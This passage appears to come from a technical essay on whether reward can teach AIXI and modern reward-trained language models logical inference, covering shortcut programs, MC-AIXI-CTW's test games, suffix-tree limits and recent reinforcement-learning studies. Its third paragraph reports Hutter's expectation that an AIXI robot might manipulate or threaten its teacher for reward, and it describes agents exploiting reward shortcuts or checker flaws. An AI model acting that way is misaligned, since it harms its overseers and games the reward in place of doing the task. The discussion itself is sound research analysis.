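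Even when reward depends on validity, a shortcut may earn as much reward as checking validity. Suppose the valid arguments in the teacher's collection happen to be the ones with short conclusions, and a 50-bit program can answer "yes" whenever the conclusion is short. If this works every time, the shortcut will always have 2^150 times the weight of the 200-bit checker. AIXI is then right to rely on the shortcut, because it is designed to maximize expected reward.

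A shortcut that fails occasionally can also last a long time. If it is wrong in one case out of a hundred, a program can combine it with a list of exceptions, which adds about 0.08 bits per case to the program's length. This program becomes as long as the checker only after about 1,900 cases. Until then, AIXI mostly follows the shortcut and misses about one reward in a hundred. A teacher who knows about the shortcut can shorten this period by choosing cases where it fails half the time. The exceptions then add a full bit per case, and the program becomes as long as the checker after 150 cases.

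Exploring agents also have to abandon a shortcut that keeps losing reward, since otherwise they wouldn't approach the best achievable value, but they may keep one that never fails. In this example AIXI doesn't need to explore to find the exceptions, because the environment prints the right answer every time.

AIXI would also learn a teacher's mistakes, just as it would learn a flaw in the proof checker. Hutter expects that an AIXI robot might manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward, which could be simpler than answering the questions. Reward favours logical behaviour only to the extent that valid answers are the best way to obtain it, which depends on the environment rather than on AIXI.

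### Nine games for MC-AIXI-CTW

Nobody can run AIXI to see what it learns, but people have run approximations. The best-known early one is MC-AIXI-CTW, which *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) describes and which appeared in a journal in 2011. It replaces the mixture over all programs with a mixture over prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit from the most recent ones:

1. The agent writes its history as a string of bits. A tree looks at the last bit, then possibly the one before it, and so on up to some maximum depth, until it reaches a leaf.
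2. Each leaf counts the zeros and ones that have followed its particular context. After a zeros and b ones, it gives the next 1 a probability of (b + 1/2)/(a + b + 1).
3. The agent averages the predictions of all possible trees, with more weight on smaller trees. There are 458,330 trees of depth five or less, and far more at greater depths. Context tree weighting, an algorithm from data compression, calculates the exact average without going through them one by one.
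4. To plan, the agent samples possible futures at random, up to a fixed number of cycles ahead, instead of adding up all of them.

The agent can't feasibly plan for its whole lifetime, so it often misses the long-term value of exploring. Its designers therefore made it occasionally take an exploratory action. They tested it on nine small problems, including noughts and crosses against a random opponent, a simplified form of poker, and a version of Pacman in which the player sees only its immediate surroundings. Hutter reported that the same agent learned all three games by trial and error, without being given the rules.

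Some of the nine problems reward something close to a logical inference. In one, the agent plays rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always repeats rock after winning with rock, and otherwise plays at random. The best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, then play paper, which is certain to win. This earns an average of 1/4 per round, while an agent that ignores the pattern can expect an average of 0. An agent that plays the best strategy acts as if it reasoned "if rock has just won, rock comes next; rock has just won; so rock comes next".

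In another, the agent moves around a four-by-four grid but can't see where it is, and it earns a reward when it reaches the bottom right corner. If three moves to the right have earned nothing, it must be in the right-hand column but not in the bottom row, so moving down will bring it to the corner within three moves. An agent using a suffix tree can learn to move down just from what tends to follow three unrewarded moves to the right.

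A third problem requires weighing uncertain evidence. A tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. Opening the right door gives a reward of 10, opening the wrong one gives −100, and listening gives −1 and reports the correct location 85 per cent of the time. After one report, opening the door that seems safe is worth −6.5 on average. After two reports that agree, the probability that the door is safe is 97 per cent, and opening it is worth about 6.7. The agent acts sensibly here by treating its conclusion as tentative, and Hutter thinks all inference about the world works this way.

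### Why suffix trees can't hold general rules

These successes show that an agent without built-in rules can behave as if it had drawn a logical conclusion. But they aren't evidence that it would learn logic, because the trees can't express a general rule of inference compactly.

To apply modus ponens, a program has to compare two strings to check that the statement after "if" is the same as the other premise. A suffix tree can do this only by listing the possibilities. To check whether a bit equals the one 20 places earlier, it has to branch on all the bits in between, which takes about a million leaves. Each leaf learns only from its own cases, so learning about one pair of statements doesn't help the tree with another.

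*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* proves that, if the trees are deep enough, the agent's predictions converge in any stationary environment where what comes next depends only on a fixed number of recent cycles. The game of valid and invalid arguments can meet this condition, since the right answer depends only on the argument the agent has just seen. But the trees would have to learn the answers more or less separately, because MC-AIXI-CTW's hypotheses in effect include a table of answers but no procedure for checking whether an argument is valid.

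It also can't become confident of a universal law, because the formula in the leaves has the same defect as Laplace's rule. After 1,000 ones in a row, it assigns only about a 3 per cent chance to the next million symbols all being ones.

### AIXI and today's networks

Neural networks can represent general rules much more compactly than suffix trees. Genewein and colleagues (2026) explain how such networks relate to AIXI. AIXI is a learning method, so its counterpart is a network's architecture together with its training method. A trained network should be compared with an AIXI that has already seen the same data.

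Large language models start by learning to predict text. Genewein and colleagues suggest viewing this stage as a resource-limited approximation of universal compression. AIXI's design would then call for adding explicit planning to the predictor. They leave open how far today's agent software does this, and how far models learn to make decisions implicitly when they are trained further by reward. They also say that AIXI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI, and that their arguments for the connection are neither complete nor conclusive. Language models therefore provide evidence about AIXI only by loose analogy.

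One line of research brings neural networks closer to Solomonoff induction by training them on the outputs of random programs, much as the Solomonoff prior weights each program by the chance of generating it with coin flips. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) trained networks this way and concluded that such data can teach them general strategies for prediction. In principle, with unlimited data and a large enough network, the network's predictions would approach those of the Solomonoff prior.

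Such a network's training data would almost never include logic. The chance that random bits begin with a particular 200-bit checker is 2^(−200), so even a trillion random programs would almost certainly not include it. AIXI needs only 220 cases to find the checker because its mixture contains every program from the beginning, however improbable. A network has to build the checker from simpler things it has learned, and may never do so. These networks also learn to predict rather than act, so they don't show what reward would add.

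### Language models trained by reward

Language models have no built-in rules of inference, but they can now produce long formal deductions. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that one AI system generated in a single batch, many with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The dispute is over where this ability comes from.

In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) reported an experiment that looks like direct support for Hutter's conjecture. The company trained a model that had already learned to predict text, rewarding it for correct final answers and for following a set format, without showing it any worked solutions at this stage. The model's success rate on problems from an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. Its written reasoning also became longer, and it began to check its own work.

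But the model had already been trained on a vast amount of human reasoning, and the reward may just have made it use what it had already learned. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after training by reward. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when allowed many attempts. This suggests that the reward made good solutions more frequent without making new ones possible.

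Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that rewarding correct answers raised one model's score on a mathematics test by about 29 percentage points, while rewarding answers at random raised it by about 21. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so most of that gain must have come from abilities the model already had. The effect was largely specific to one family of models.

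Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, report evidence on the other side. They trained a small model by reward for much longer than usual and on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that the original model failed however many attempts it had. Both sides may be right about their own experiments, since short training might mainly bring out existing abilities while long training adds to them.

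If reward mostly brings out what the training text supplied, language models resemble Hutter's account of supervised learning more than his conjecture about logic. In that account, the agent learns a relation from examples, and rewards add only the small extension needed to use it. If long training creates methods of reasoning that the text did not supply, language models are closer to his conjecture.

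A cleaner experiment would train a network without any human text, in an environment where reward depends on validity, and then test it on longer arguments than any it saw in training. Success would support the idea that reward can lead a limited agent to choose its actions by something like rules of inference. It would not show what AIXI does, because training a network searches only some of the programs that AIXI weighs, and in a different order. Answering the question for AIXI requires a proof. For example, a proof could show that, for some reasonable class of universal machines, the number of mistakes a long-horizon AIXI makes about validity grows with the length of the checker and not with 2 to the power of that length.
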